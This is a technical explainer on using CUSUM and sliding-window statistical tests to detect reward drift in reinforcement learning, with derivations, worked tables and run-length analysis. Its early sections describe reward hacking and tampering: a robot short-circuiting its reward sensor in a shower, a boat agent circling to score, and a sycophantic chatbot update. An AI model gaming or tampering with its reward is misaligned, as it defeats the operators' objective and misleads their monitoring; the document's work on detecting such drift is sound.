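# CUSUM and Sliding-Window Tests as Detectors of Reward Drift

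## Watching a reward stream for a change

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called the agent, acts, and a reward function scores the result with a number called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. The rewards form a stream over time, with one entry per step, per episode (a complete attempt at the task, such as one game or one drive) or per training batch. Every reward stream fluctuates, but a lasting change can mean that the agent's surroundings have changed, that the reward function has changed, or that the agent now collects reward without doing its job. CUSUM (cumulative sum) and sliding-window tests are two families of statistical procedures that look for such lasting changes.

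CUSUM and sliding-window tests are both older than reinforcement learning. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) traces the problem to factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s, when Shewhart proposed an alarm whenever a single measurement fell outside fixed limits. His rule is easy to run but can be very slow to catch small changes, because it ignores every earlier measurement. Page later suggested using moving averages or cumulative sums of past data instead.

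### Who has access to the stream

Whoever runs the training has access to the rewards as it happens. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) ran a detector while two cooperating agents trained. One agent saw the colour of a goal and had to signal it to the other. The detector monitored the total reward of each 25-step episode and did not affect the learning.

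An agent may stop learning once it is deployed. Greenberg and Mannor (2020) study this setting in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, and in a blog post on the same work Greenberg describes the pipeline as training, freezing, testing and production. His examples are autonomous driving and automatic insulin injection, where nobody wants the agent to keep experimenting. Training may take millions of episodes, but Greenberg and Mannor point out that operators often need to know about a change within tens of episodes.

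Some developers keep training a model while people use it, as Cursor does with its coding agent, Composer. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, the rewards are based on user behaviour, such as whether a user kept a suggested edit or sent a dissatisfied follow-up, and a new version can ship as often as every five hours.

A frozen agent is easier to monitor than one in training. Its rewards should keep the same distribution as long as its surroundings stay the same, whereas the rewards of an agent in training shift even when nothing is wrong. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva warn that exploration noise and ordinary learning can cause unstable alarms.

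### Proxy reward and true reward

The proxy reward is the number that the reward function computes. It stands in for the true reward, the designers' actual objective, which is usually impossible to measure directly. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a traffic-control example in which average speed stands in for short commutes. The paper defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions of some base policy, such as ordinary human driving. The correlation may fail once the agent behaves differently from that policy, and the paper describes an agent that ended up with a lower true reward than typical human drivers.

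Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use "reward hacking" to describe when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. They prove that, when every randomised policy is allowed, a proxy can be unhackable only if either it or the true reward is constant. A real training run explores far fewer policies, but the theorem gives little reason to hope for a proxy whose design guarantees it is safe.

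Two papers give formulas relating the observed reward to the true reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) writes the observed reward as C(r), where r is the true reward and C is a corruption function that may vary by state. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies language models rewarded by another language model acting as judge, and writes the judge's score as true reward plus bias plus noise. In both cases, a monitor of the reward stream receives only the observed reward and has no access to the true reward or to what distorted it.

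### Four causes of reward drift

Reward drift is a lasting change, sudden or gradual, in the distribution of the reward stream or in its relation to the true reward. It has four main causes, which require different repairs.

A change in the environment can lower an agent's rewards. Greenberg and Mannor trained an agent to control HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, then kept the agent fixed while they changed gravity or the robot's mass. The agent's rewards fell. Greenberg suggests that unfamiliar weather or worn brakes could similarly lower a driving agent's rewards.

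Developers may also edit the reward function. OpenAI reports that its ChatGPT model update of 25 April 2025, which made the model sycophantic, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that the update's changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI did not need a detector to learn that the reward had changed, but it was surprised by the effect on the model's behaviour.

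A third possibility is that the channel carrying the reward breaks or comes under the agent's control. Everitt and colleagues imagine a house robot that discovers it can get the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. An agent that hijacks the channel outright is "wireheading". *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses "reward tampering" only for an agent's improper influence on the reward process itself, not for gaming the reward function.

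Gaming is the fourth cause. Everitt and colleagues describe an experiment by Amodei and Clark with a boat-racing game, in which the agent learned to score highly by circling in a small lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, though it lost every race. The sensor worked and nobody had changed the reward function, but the agent had learned to exploit it. Everitt and colleagues group this case with the shower as "reward corruption", which suits their mathematics. The distinction still matters to an engineer, because a new sensor would not stop the boat from circling.

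### The change-point model

Statisticians use one model for all four causes. The rewards follow one probability distribution, f₀, before an unknown time step called the change point, usually written ν, and another, f₁, from that step on. In the simplest version, the rewards are also independent. The textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* mostly treats ν as a fixed unknown number because people seldom have good prior information about when changes occur. When they do have it, for instance from reliability studies of a machine part, a Bayesian version assigns ν a probability distribution.

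Rewards fit this model imperfectly. Greenberg and Mannor found that rewards in HalfCheetah stayed correlated for hundreds of time steps and that their variance kept changing within the episode. They therefore assume independence only between episodes. The single change point is also an idealisation. When Wang and colleagues dated the start of reward hacking in their training runs, the reasonable candidates in one run ranged from step 301 to step 443.

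### Why fewer false alarms cost more delay

An alarm before the change point, or in a stream that never changes, is a false alarm. The average run length is the mean number of observations before an alarm. In a stream that never changes, this is the mean time to a false alarm, so a larger value is better. If an agent completes 1,000 episodes a day and the monitor checks each one, an average run length of 1,000 means about one false alarm a day. Greenberg and Mannor instead state their tolerance as the probability of a false alarm within a given number of episodes; in HalfCheetah they aimed for 5% per 50 episodes.

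Detection delay is the number of observations from the change point to the first alarm after it. It depends partly on when the change comes, so theorists tend to quote a worst case. In simulations by Halme and Koivunen, the delay was longest when the change came at the first observation, before the detector had accumulated anything.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off between false alarms and detection delay with a simulation. The observations had mean 0 and standard deviation 1 until observation 500, when the mean rose to 0.1, a shift too faint to see by eye. CUSUM converts the observations into a score that stays near zero before a change and tends to climb after it. With the alarm threshold at 2, the alarm came 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have been crossed sooner after the change, but the score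 had already crossed it at observation 112, a false alarm nearly 400 observations before the change. Noise often raises the score slightly but seldom raises it far, so a higher threshold makes false alarms rarer, but the score then takes longer to reach it after a real change.

This is a single simulated path. After the change, the score rises by an average of 0.005 per observation (half the square of the shift), so a steady climb from 0 to 2 would take 400 observations. Random fluctuation shortens the wait, but usually not to 60 observations, as it did here.

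A theorem by Lai, which Halme and Koivunen review, limits how short the average delay can be. If γ is the required average run length before a false alarm, then for large γ no detector can bring the worst-case average delay much below log γ divided by I. Here I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily one can tell f₁ from f₀. For normally distributed rewards whose mean shifts by μ standard deviations, I equals μ²/2. A tenfold increase in γ therefore adds about 18 observations to the minimum delay when the shift is half a standard deviation, and about 460 when it is a tenth.

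### Detecting a change and judging it

These unsupervised monitors need no labelled examples of failure. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025), for instance, runs CUSUM and a window method against a reference dataset without using labels at monitoring time. But a detector does need a reference to measure deviations from. In quality control, according to *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), the baseline mean is typically a target value or an estimate from preliminary data. Greenberg and Mannor use recorded episodes they assume to be valid, such as those from a test period before a product goes on sale. They recorded up to 10,000, but found that 300 gave reasonable results in HalfCheetah.

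A valid baseline must come from a period when the boat was racing as intended. If the boat was already circling the lagoon when the baseline was recorded, the monitor will treat circling as normal and may well raise an alarm when the boat starts to race.

Even with a sound baseline, an alarm shows only that recent rewards differ from earlier ones, and perhaps in which direction. Greenberg and Mannor test for falling rewards, which makes sense for worn brakes, though they note that the method could be adapted to detect any change. The shower and the lagoon both raise the observed reward, as does genuine improvement.

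No statistic of the observed rewards can settle whether a change is for the better without an assumption about how the reward could have gone wrong. This follows from an argument by Everitt and colleagues. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that when the true reward in some state is r, the agent observes C(r). In a second world, the true reward in that state is 1 − r, and the channel subtracts its input from 1 before applying C. The agent there observes C(1 − (1 − r)) = C(r). The two reward streams are identical, but a state with a high true reward in one world has a low true reward in the other.

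The judgement has to come from elsewhere, usually from a person who looks at what the agent has been doing. The responses Greenberg lists allow for such a review: a human driver takes over, the patient sees a doctor, or the developers receive a dump of the data. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva likewise treat detection as a step before any decision about how to adapt.

### Online alarms and retrospective searches

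An online detector decides after each new reward whether to raise an alarm, using only the rewards received so far. A retrospective, or offline, search tries to locate the change point in a completed record. *Change Detection Algorithms* treats the retrospective version as a choice among many hypotheses: that no change occurred, that one occurred at the first observation, that one occurred at the second, and so on.

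The two jobs complement each other, because the time of an alarm is a poor estimate of when the change happened. In the example from Xie and colleagues, the alarm came around observation 560, so an engineer who searched the logs there for a cause would have looked about 60 observations too late. The same statistics can often do both jobs. *Unsupervised Change Point Detection for heterogeneous sensor signals* (2023) describes standard CUSUM as an online algorithm for a single change, with later variants for offline use and for several changes.

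### Two families of detector

CUSUM keeps a running sum of the evidence for a change, resets it to zero whenever it turns negative, and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar conditions in reinforcement learning, includes a version that can run on reward residuals, the differences between actual and expected rewards. The paper rates this version as appropriate for sustained changes but possibly less effective for brief anomalies.

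Sliding-window tests compare the most recent block of rewards with an earlier block, or with the baseline, and raise an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would readily explain. They may compare only the average reward or the whole distribution, and the window length determines how much of the recent past they use for each decision.

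## How CUSUM detects a shift in mean reward

### The evidence in a single reward

For each reward x, CUSUM computes the log-likelihood ratio log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)), where f₀ and f₁ are the reward distributions before and after the change. The ratio is positive when x is more likely under f₁ than under f₀, and negative when it is less likely. The probabilities of independent rewards multiply, so their logarithms add, and a running sum of these ratios measures the total evidence for a change.

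Suppose that the rewards follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and that the change moves the mean to m + d while s stays the same. The normal density is proportional to exp(−(x − mean)²/2s²). The constant factors cancel, and the log-likelihood ratio becomes

[(x − m)² − (x − m − d)²] / 2s² = (d/s²)(x − m − d/2).

The sign of a reward's log-likelihood ratio depends only on which side of the midpoint, m + d/2, the reward falls. If the baseline mean m is 10, the standard deviation is 2 and the drop to be detected is 2, then d = −2 and the midpoint is 9. A reward of 7 adds (−2/4)(7 − 9) = 1 to the sum, because it is e¹, or about 2.7, times as probable with a mean of 8 as with a mean of 10. A reward of 9 adds nothing, and a reward of 11 subtracts 1.

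Before the change, x − m averages zero, so each reward adds −d²/2s² to the sum on average. After the change, x − m averages d, so each reward adds +d²/2s² on average. The sum therefore drifts down before the change and up after it, whether the mean reward rises or falls. In the example, the drift switches from −0.5 to +0.5 per reward.

The drift changes from negative to positive in the same way for any two different distributions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from Lai's theorem, written here as D(f₁‖f₀) = ∫ f₁(x) log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) dx, is the average log-likelihood ratio of a reward drawn from f₁. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. As Xie and colleagues note, the average score per reward is −D(f₀‖f₁) before the change and +D(f₁‖f₀) after it.

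CUSUM uses a different formula but the same procedure when rewards record only success or failure. If the success rate falls from 80% to 60%, each success adds log(0.6/0.8) = −0.29 to the sum and each failure adds log(0.4/0.2) = 0.69. The average increment is then about −0.09 per episode before the change and +0.10 after it.

### Accumulating the evidence and resetting it

A plain running total Sₙ of these scores makes a poor alarm. With a drift of −0.5 per reward, the total would stand near −500 after 1,000 normal rewards, and a real change would need about 1,000 more rewards just to bring it back to zero. CUSUM instead measures how far the total has risen above its lowest point so far:

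Wₙ = Sₙ − min(S₀, …, Sₙ).

The same quantity follows from a simple recursion. Start with W₀ = 0, add the score of each new reward, and replace any negative result with zero:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + log(f₁(xₙ)/f₀(xₙ))).

The alarm comes when Wₙ first reaches a threshold b. The monitor has to store only one number between rewards.

*Change Detection Algorithms* derives the recursion in two further ways, which help to explain the reset. One starts from Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which adds up log-likelihood ratios until the total leaves a fixed interval and then accepts one of two hypotheses. According to *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), no test with the same error rates needs fewer independent observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. Page proposed restarting the test whenever it accepted "no change", and each CUSUM reset is one of these restarts.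 He suggested setting the lower end of the interval at zero, which was later proved optimal.

The other derivation treats the change time as an unknown to estimate. Each possible starting point has a total, the sum of the scores from that point to the present. Wₙ is the largest of these totals, or zero if they are all negative, so it measures the evidence for a change at the best-fitting time. If the scores since some starting point sum to less than zero, leaving them out will always give a higher total, so a reset discards that starting point.

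### Slack, threshold and direction

Practitioners usually work in units of the standard deviation. They convert each reward to z = (x − m)/s and keep two sums, one for increases and one for decreases:

- Upper side: Uₙ = max(0, Uₙ₋₁ + zₙ − k)
- Lower side: Lₙ = max(0, Lₙ₋₁ − zₙ − k)

Both sums start at zero, and the detector raises an alarm when either reaches the threshold h. An operator who cares about only one direction can drop the other sum to avoid its false alarms.

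The slack k is half the shift the detector should catch, measured in standard deviations, so k = |d|/2s. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives k = 0.5 as a common default, which targets a shift of one standard deviation. Subtracting half the shift puts the dividing line midway between the two means. Nie and Yue (2026), in *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features*, point out that the sum then falls as steeply before the change as it rises after it. Moving the line toward either mean would weaken one of the two drifts.

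Operators seldom know the size of a future shift. *Change Detection Algorithms* offers three options for the size to design for: the smallest shift that could occur, the most likely one, or the one that would do the most harm if missed. The detector is optimal only for the chosen size, and a poor choice can delay detection considerably.

The thresholds b and h use different units. The log-likelihood ratio is 2k times the standardised increment, so b = 2kh. The thresholds are equal at k = 0.5, but at k = 0.25, h = 4 corresponds to b = 2. The difference matters because the theoretical guarantees apply to b.

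### Twelve rewards by hand

In this example, the baseline mean is 10, the standard deviation is 2, k = 0.5 and h = 4. The first five rewards follow the baseline, and the mean shifts at the sixth.

| Reward number | Reward | Added to lower side | Lower-side sum | Upper-side sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
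| 5 | 8 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 6 (change) | 7 | +1.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 7 | 8 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 8 | 6 | +1.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 7 | +1.0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 11 | 6 | +1.5 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 12 | 8 | +0.5 | 6.5 | 0 |

The lower-side sum passes the threshold h = 4 at the tenth reward, the fifth after the change. With h = 5, the alarm would come one reward later. Because k = 0.5, the sum is also a log-likelihood ratio. Its value at the alarm is 4.5, so the fifth through tenth rewards are together about 90 (e⁴·⁵) times as probable with a mean of 8 as with a mean of 10.

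No reward in the table is extreme enough to trigger a Shewhart alarm with the usual limits of three standard deviations, since the lowest, 6, is two standard deviations below the baseline mean. The reset also matters, because without it the lower-side total would have fallen to −3 by the fourth reward and risen to only 1.5 by the tenth.

The table also gives an estimate of when the change happened. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the first reward after the sum was last at zero, which here is the fifth. The estimate is one reward early because the change began at the sixth, but the fifth happened to be low.

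### The Page–Hinkley variant

CUSUM needs a baseline mean, which can be supplied in several ways. *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Liu, Lee and Shroff, 2018) uses CUSUM to monitor the rewards of a bandit, a task in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. For each option, the paper's version of CUSUM uses the average of the first M rewards as a fixed baseline. The paper also describes the Page–Hinkley test as a variant that replaces this fixed average with the running average of all rewards so far, including the newest.

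Page–Hinkley does not need a separate baseline period, but rewards from after the change enter its running average and pull it towards the new level. In the twelve-reward example, this prevents the alarm. The running average falls from 10 to 8.4 by the twelfth reward. With the same slack and threshold, the lower-side sum peaks at about 2.9 at the eleventh reward, below the threshold of 4. If later rewards kept averaging about 7.3, the gap between the running average and that level would be smaller than the slack by about the fourteenth reward, and the sum would then tend to fall.

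The very short history causes the problem here. After 1,000 normal rewards, the first five low ones would move the running average by only about 0.01, so the two methods would behave almost identically.

### What theory guarantees

The classical guarantees assume that rewards are independent, which those within an episode often are not, and that f₀ and f₁ are known exactly.

In 1971 Lorden proposed judging a detector by its average delay in the worst case, when the change comes at the least favourable time and follows the least favourable sequence of normal rewards. For CUSUM, that sequence leaves the sum at zero when the change comes. The twelve-reward example was slightly more favourable because the sum was already at 0.5.

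Lorden proved that CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the best achievable as the required time between false alarms grows. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, strengthened this to an exact result by proving that no detector with at least as long a mean time to a false alarm has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. Xie and colleagues state the exact result for a slightly modified recursion, in which the sum can fall below zero before the next step resets it. With a positive threshold, both versions raise the alarm at the same step.

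Lorden's criterion is pessimistic because it assumes the worst possible history, which rarely occurs in practice. Pollak's alternative averages over the histories in which no alarm has yet occurred and takes the worst case only over the time of the change. Xie and colleagues report that CUSUM is also optimal under this criterion in the limit of rare false alarms.

The repeated-test derivation also implies that the mean time to a false alarm is at least e^b. Each cycle starts with the sum at zero and ends when the sum either returns to zero or below, or reaches b. While nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio at the end of a cycle averages at most 1. Because the ratio is never negative, the probability that it reaches e^b and triggers an alarm is at most e^−b. A false alarm therefore takes at least e^b cycles on average, and each cycle uses at least one reward. An operator who wants a mean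 of at least γ rewards before a false alarm can set b = log γ.

After the change, the sum rises by D(f₁‖f₀) per reward on average, so the delay is roughly b/D(f₁‖f₀). With b = log γ, the delay is log γ/D(f₁‖f₀), which by Lai's theorem is the lower limit for any detector when γ is large. For normal rewards, a one-standard-deviation shift gives D = 0.5 and a delay of about 8 rewards at b = 4. The success rate that falls from 80% to 60% gives D = 0.10 and a delay of about 38 episodes at the same threshold.

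Nie and Yue stress that the optimality result no longer applies when the distributions are not fully known. This is usually the case when monitoring rewards, where one may have a good sample of normal rewards but can only guess at f₁. The recursion can still be used to detect a shift, but its false-alarm rate and delay must be calculated or simulated.

### The bound against actual run lengths

The bound e^b is valid but greatly underestimates the mean time to a false alarm. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (Gandy and Kvaløy, 2011) gives a mean of 100 for a one-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5, h = 2.84 and a known baseline, while the bound is only e²·⁸⁴, or about 17. The bound is low because it counts every cycle as a single reward, though many last longer, and ignores how far the sum overshoots the threshold.

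A well-known approximation by Siegmund corrects for both. If the standardised sum has an average drift of Δ per reward, its average run length is about

(e^(−2Δc) + 2Δc − 1)/2Δ², with c = h + 1.166.

At k = 0.5, a shift of one standard deviation changes the drift from −0.5 to +0.5. The formula reproduces Gandy and Kvaløy's value of 100 and gives the following results for the two thresholds used above.

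| | h = 4 | h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on mean time to a false alarm, e^h | 55 | 148 |
| Approximate mean time, one-sided | 338 | 938 |
| Approximate mean time, two-sided | 169 | 469 |
| Delay estimated as h/D, shift of one standard deviation | 8 | 10 |
| Approximate mean delay for the same shift | 8.3 | 10.3 |

The actual time to a false alarm is about six times the bound, while the simple delay formula is accurate to within half a reward. Raising h from 4 to 5 nearly triples the time between false alarms and lengthens the delay by two rewards.

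Setting the threshold from the bound therefore delays detection unnecessarily. For a mean of 1,000 rewards before a false alarm, the bound gives h = 6.9. At that threshold, one-sided CUSUM averages about 6,400 rewards between false alarms and takes about 14 rewards to detect a shift of one standard deviation. A threshold of about 5.1 meets the requirement and detects the same shift in 10 or 11 rewards. The documentation for SAS, a statistics package, lists several published tables for choosing h and k. Software can also compute the values directly, as JMP's *Statistical Details for Average Run Length* (2026) describes.

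In the source code of Menelaus, a Python library for detecting drift, the two-sided CUSUM has a default slack of 0.005 and threshold of 5, and it raises no alarm during the first 30 observations after each start or restart. After that, Siegmund's approximation gives a mean wait of at most about 19 more observations before a false alarm, even with a perfectly known baseline. Running the detector on rewards with these settings will therefore produce frequent alarms unrelated to the agent. The description in the code lists the default threshold as 50 instead, which would lengthen the mean wait to about 1,560 observations.

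### When the baseline comes from a short sample

The run lengths so far assume that the operator knows the normal mean and standard deviation. In practice, the operator estimates both from a sample, and small errors matter because CUSUM adds up every deviation. If the estimated mean is too high by 0.2 standard deviations, the lower-side sum gains an extra 0.2 at every reward.

The following table uses Siegmund's approximation for a one-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 4, assuming the standard deviation is correct. The intended mean time to a false alarm is 338 rewards. The last two columns show the effect of a baseline mean that is off by one standard error, the typical error for a sample of that length.

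| Rewards in the baseline | Standard error, in standard deviations | Mean time to a false alarm, error towards alarms | Mean time to a false alarm, error away from alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.18 | 111 | 1,230 |
| 300 | 0.06 | 232 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 275 | 418 |

About one baseline in six will give worse results than the "towards alarms" column shows. With 30 baseline rewards, an error in the other direction lengthens the mean delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 8.3 rewards to 11.5. Gandy and Kvaløy also found that estimation error had a substantial effect on run lengths, even with 1,000 baseline observations. Lombard and Hawkins (2019), in *CUSUM Average Run Length*, say that run lengths come close to those for known parameters only when the baseline has many hundreds of readings.

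Errors in the standard deviation do similar damage. Suppose the first five rewards of the worked example had served as the baseline. Their mean is exactly 10, but their sample standard deviation is 1.58 instead of 2. Every later deviation then looks larger than it is, so the alarm comes at the eighth reward instead of the tenth. But the mean time to a false alarm also drops, from 338 rewards to about 84.

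Averaging over many possible baselines can hide the problem. In the first row of the table, the average of 111 and 1,230 is about 670, twice the intended value, yet an operator with the baseline that gives 111 gets false alarms three times as often as planned. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) warns that estimated limits can make early false alarms more likely even when the average run length increases. Gandy and Kvaløy show that adjusting the threshold to restore the intended average makes short run lengths more common, because a few very long ones dominate that average.

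They propose protecting the individual operator instead. Their method draws many artificial baselines from the real one (bootstrapping) and recalculates the required threshold for each. The operator uses the spread of these thresholds to estimate how far off the original might be, and raises it accordingly. In their example, the adjusted detector had a mean time to a false alarm of at least 100 for about 90% of baselines, and detection took only modestly longer.

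A self-starting CUSUM instead compares each new observation with the mean and standard deviation of all earlier ones, then transforms the result to follow a standard normal distribution exactly. Lombard and Hawkins explain that, for independent normal data, the average run length before a false alarm is then the same as if the true mean and standard deviation were known, even without a large initial sample.

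Keefe, Woodall and Jones-Farmer objected in 2015 that users with different initial readings would still experience different false-alarm rates. Lombard and Hawkins reply that their method requires fresh initial readings after every alarm, so no user keeps an unlucky baseline for long. This answers the objection for users who follow that rule. However, Gandy and Kvaløy observe that users commonly keep the same estimates after an alarm, and sometimes run several monitors from one baseline. Anyone who monitors a frozen agent against a single set of recorded episodes is also reusing one baseline, and needs a threshold that keeps false alarms acceptably rare for that particular set.

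After an alarm, Menelaus re-estimates the mean and standard deviation from the last 30 observations. If the alarm comes five rewards after the change, as in the worked example, 25 of those observations are from before the change. The new baseline mean is then close to the old level, so the detector may raise a second alarm for the same change as soon as its 30-observation pause ends. Estimating the baseline from the rewards received during the pause would avoid mixing rewards from before and after the change.

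A designer can also choose the slack to allow for error in the estimated baseline. Liu and colleagues subtract a slack of ε from each deviation and assume that every change of interest moves the mean by at least 3ε. If the estimated baseline is within ε of the true mean, the sum has no upward drift before the change and rises by at least ε per reward, on average, after it. This holds for any reward distribution because it depends only on the means, but it gives no guarantee for shifts smaller than 3ε.

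## How sliding-window mean-shift and likelihood-ratio tests work

Unlike CUSUM, which stores only a running sum, a sliding-window test keeps the last w rewards, dropping the oldest as each new one arrives. It compares their average with an earlier average.

### A fixed reference or a moving one

The earlier average can come from a fixed baseline, such as a set of valid episodes from a frozen agent. Let m and s again be the baseline mean and standard deviation. The average of w independent rewards has a standard deviation of s/√w, so the test statistic is

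z = (window mean − m) / (s/√w).

With no change, z averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1. Once a shift of δ standard deviations fills the window, z averages δ√w. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics* (Romano, Eckley and colleagues, 2021) calls this test MOSUM, for "moving sum". If the operator has to estimate m from r baseline rewards, the denominator becomes s√(1/w + 1/r).

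The alternative is to use two adjacent windows of w rewards each, which move along the stream together. The older window then serves as the baseline for the newer one. If D is the newer average minus the older average, the statistic is

z = D / (s√(2/w)).

The 2 appears because each average now contains the noise of w rewards. *Change Detection Algorithms* calls this design a "filtered derivative" and notes that it is common in image processing, where a jump in brightness marks the edge of an object.

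A fixed reference suits a frozen agent, but it soon goes out of date if the agent is still training, so a comparison with the recent past makes more sense. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025) lists both kinds of comparison among the ways to monitor accelerator data, including versions that compare whole distributions.

### Why the mean-shift and likelihood-ratio tests coincide

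A likelihood-ratio test for adjacent windows measures how much better two separate means fit the 2w rewards than one common mean does. The true means are unknown, so the test uses the best-fitting ones, which makes it a generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test.

For normal rewards with a known standard deviation, the best-fitting means are simple averages. With separate means, these are the averages of the two windows. With a common mean, it is the midpoint between them, which lies D/2 from each. Moving from separate means to the common mean therefore adds (D/2)² to the squared error for each of the 2w rewards on average, or wD²/2 in total. The normal log-likelihood is minus the squared error divided by 2s², plus a constant, so the maximised log-likelihood ratio is

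wD²/(4s²) = z²/2.

An alarm at |z| ≥ 3 is therefore the same as an alarm at a log-likelihood ratio of 4.5 or more, so running both tests on the same windows provides no independent check. The only difference is that z keeps the direction of the change, which squaring removes.

If s is unknown and the test estimates one standard deviation from both windows, z becomes Student's t, and the log-likelihood ratio becomes w log(1 + t²/(2w − 2)). The two statistics still rank any two pairs of windows in the same order, but thresholds based on the normal distribution no longer apply. If the likelihood ratio also allows each window its own standard deviation, the tests differ, because the ratio can then rise when rewards become more variable while their mean stays the same.

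The two tests also differ for rewards that record only success or failure, especially when the success rate is close to 0% or 100%. Suppose an agent succeeds in 12 of 20 episodes and then in 8 of the next 20. With the usual pooled estimate of the variance, z²/2 is 0.80 and the exact log-likelihood ratio is 0.81. If it succeeds in all 20 and then in 16, z²/2 is 2.2 but the exact ratio is 3.0. With an alarm threshold of 2.5, only the likelihood-ratio test would raise an alarm in the second case.

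### How the signal fades

The following table shows the results of both window designs, with w = 4, on the twelve rewards from the CUSUM example (baseline mean 10, standard deviation 2, shift at the sixth reward). Adjacent windows give no result until the eighth reward.

| Rewards so far | Mean of newest four | Mean of previous four | z, adjacent windows | z, fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
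| 8 | 7.25 | 10.50 | −2.30 | −2.75 |
| 9 | 7.50 | 9.75 | −1.59 | −2.50 |
| 10 | 7.50 | 9.25 | −1.24 | −2.50 |
| 11 | 7.00 | 8.75 | −1.24 | −3.00 |
| 12 | 7.50 | 7.25 | +0.18 | −2.50 |

The adjacent-window statistic peaks at the eighth reward and is close to zero at the twelfth, although the rewards are still low. By then the test is comparing low rewards with low rewards, because both windows contain only rewards from after the change, except for the fifth reward in the older window, which happened to be low as well. The fixed-reference statistic stays between −2.5 and −3 because its baseline remains 10.

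On average, the adjacent-window signal rises linearly for w rewards after a sudden change, as the newer window fills with post-change rewards. It then falls linearly to zero over the next w rewards, as the older window fills with them too. In the example, the low fifth reward made the peak come one reward earlier than this pattern predicts.

A return to zero therefore does not mean that the agent has recovered. A monitor with adjacent windows has to test often enough to catch the change, record each alarm, and keep it open until someone has investigated. If an agent completes 1,000 episodes a day and w is 50, the expected signal disappears 100 episodes after the change, or in about 2.4 hours. Someone who checks the current value of z once a day would probably see nothing unusual. The fading also affects measured accuracy when a scoring rule counts every later window as a positive.

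One change may produce several alarms in a row near the statistic's peak. *Change Detection Algorithms* suggests counting how often the statistic crosses its threshold within a fixed period and declaring a change only after a set number of crossings. Two is often a convenient choice. This also filters out some isolated false alarms, though a brief peak may no longer trigger an alarm.

A fixed reference window keeps the signal from fading but makes any error in the baseline permanent. The test also keeps signalling after a harmless change until the operator replaces the baseline. With adjacent windows, the test stops signalling on its own after a change, whether the change was harmless or harmful.

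### How long the window must be

A shift of δ standard deviations gives adjacent windows an expected peak of δ√(w/2). For this peak to reach 3, the window length must be

w = 18/δ².

Detecting a shift of half a standard deviation takes windows of 72 rewards, and detecting a shift of a tenth takes windows of 1,800. The monitor stores twice that many rewards because it keeps two windows. If a fixed reference with an accurately known mean replaces one of them, the remaining window can be half as long. Its length is then 9/δ², where δ is the shift in standard deviations, which gives 36 and 900 rewards for the same two shifts.

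These window lengths give z an average peak of 3. Noise moves z up or down by about 1, so z is below 3 about half the time at the expected peak. It may still reach 3 at nearby steps, but reliable detection requires longer windows.

Romano and colleagues simulated the test with a fixed reference and w = 50. It quickly detected a shift of one standard deviation but missed a shift of 0.2 standard deviations because the window was too short. Under the formula, the expected value of z is 7.1 for the larger shift but only 1.4 for the smaller one.

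Longer windows react more slowly to large shifts. With adjacent windows of 1,800 rewards each, a shift of one standard deviation takes about 180 rewards to bring the expected z to 3, because the new rewards make up only a small part of the window. With windows of 18, it takes 18 rewards. No single window length is therefore best when the size of the shift is unknown, and the same is true of the slack in CUSUM.

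### Scanning every split point

A GLR scan removes the choice of window length. After each new reward, it tries every way of splitting the stream into an earlier and a later part. For a split after reward τ of n, with a difference D between the two averages, the log-likelihood ratio is

[τ(n − τ)/n] × D²/(2s²).

The scan uses the largest of these values as its statistic and estimates that the change happened at the corresponding split. If both parts have length w, the formula reduces to wD²/(4s²), the value for adjacent windows.

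In the twelve-reward example, the GLR statistic rises from 2.64 at the eighth reward to 3.26 at the twelfth, while the adjacent-window value falls from 2.64 to 0.02. The GLR statistic does not fall because the scan can keep the split near the change and lengthen the part after it. At the twelfth reward, the best split comes after the fourth, which places the change at the fifth reward, as CUSUM did.

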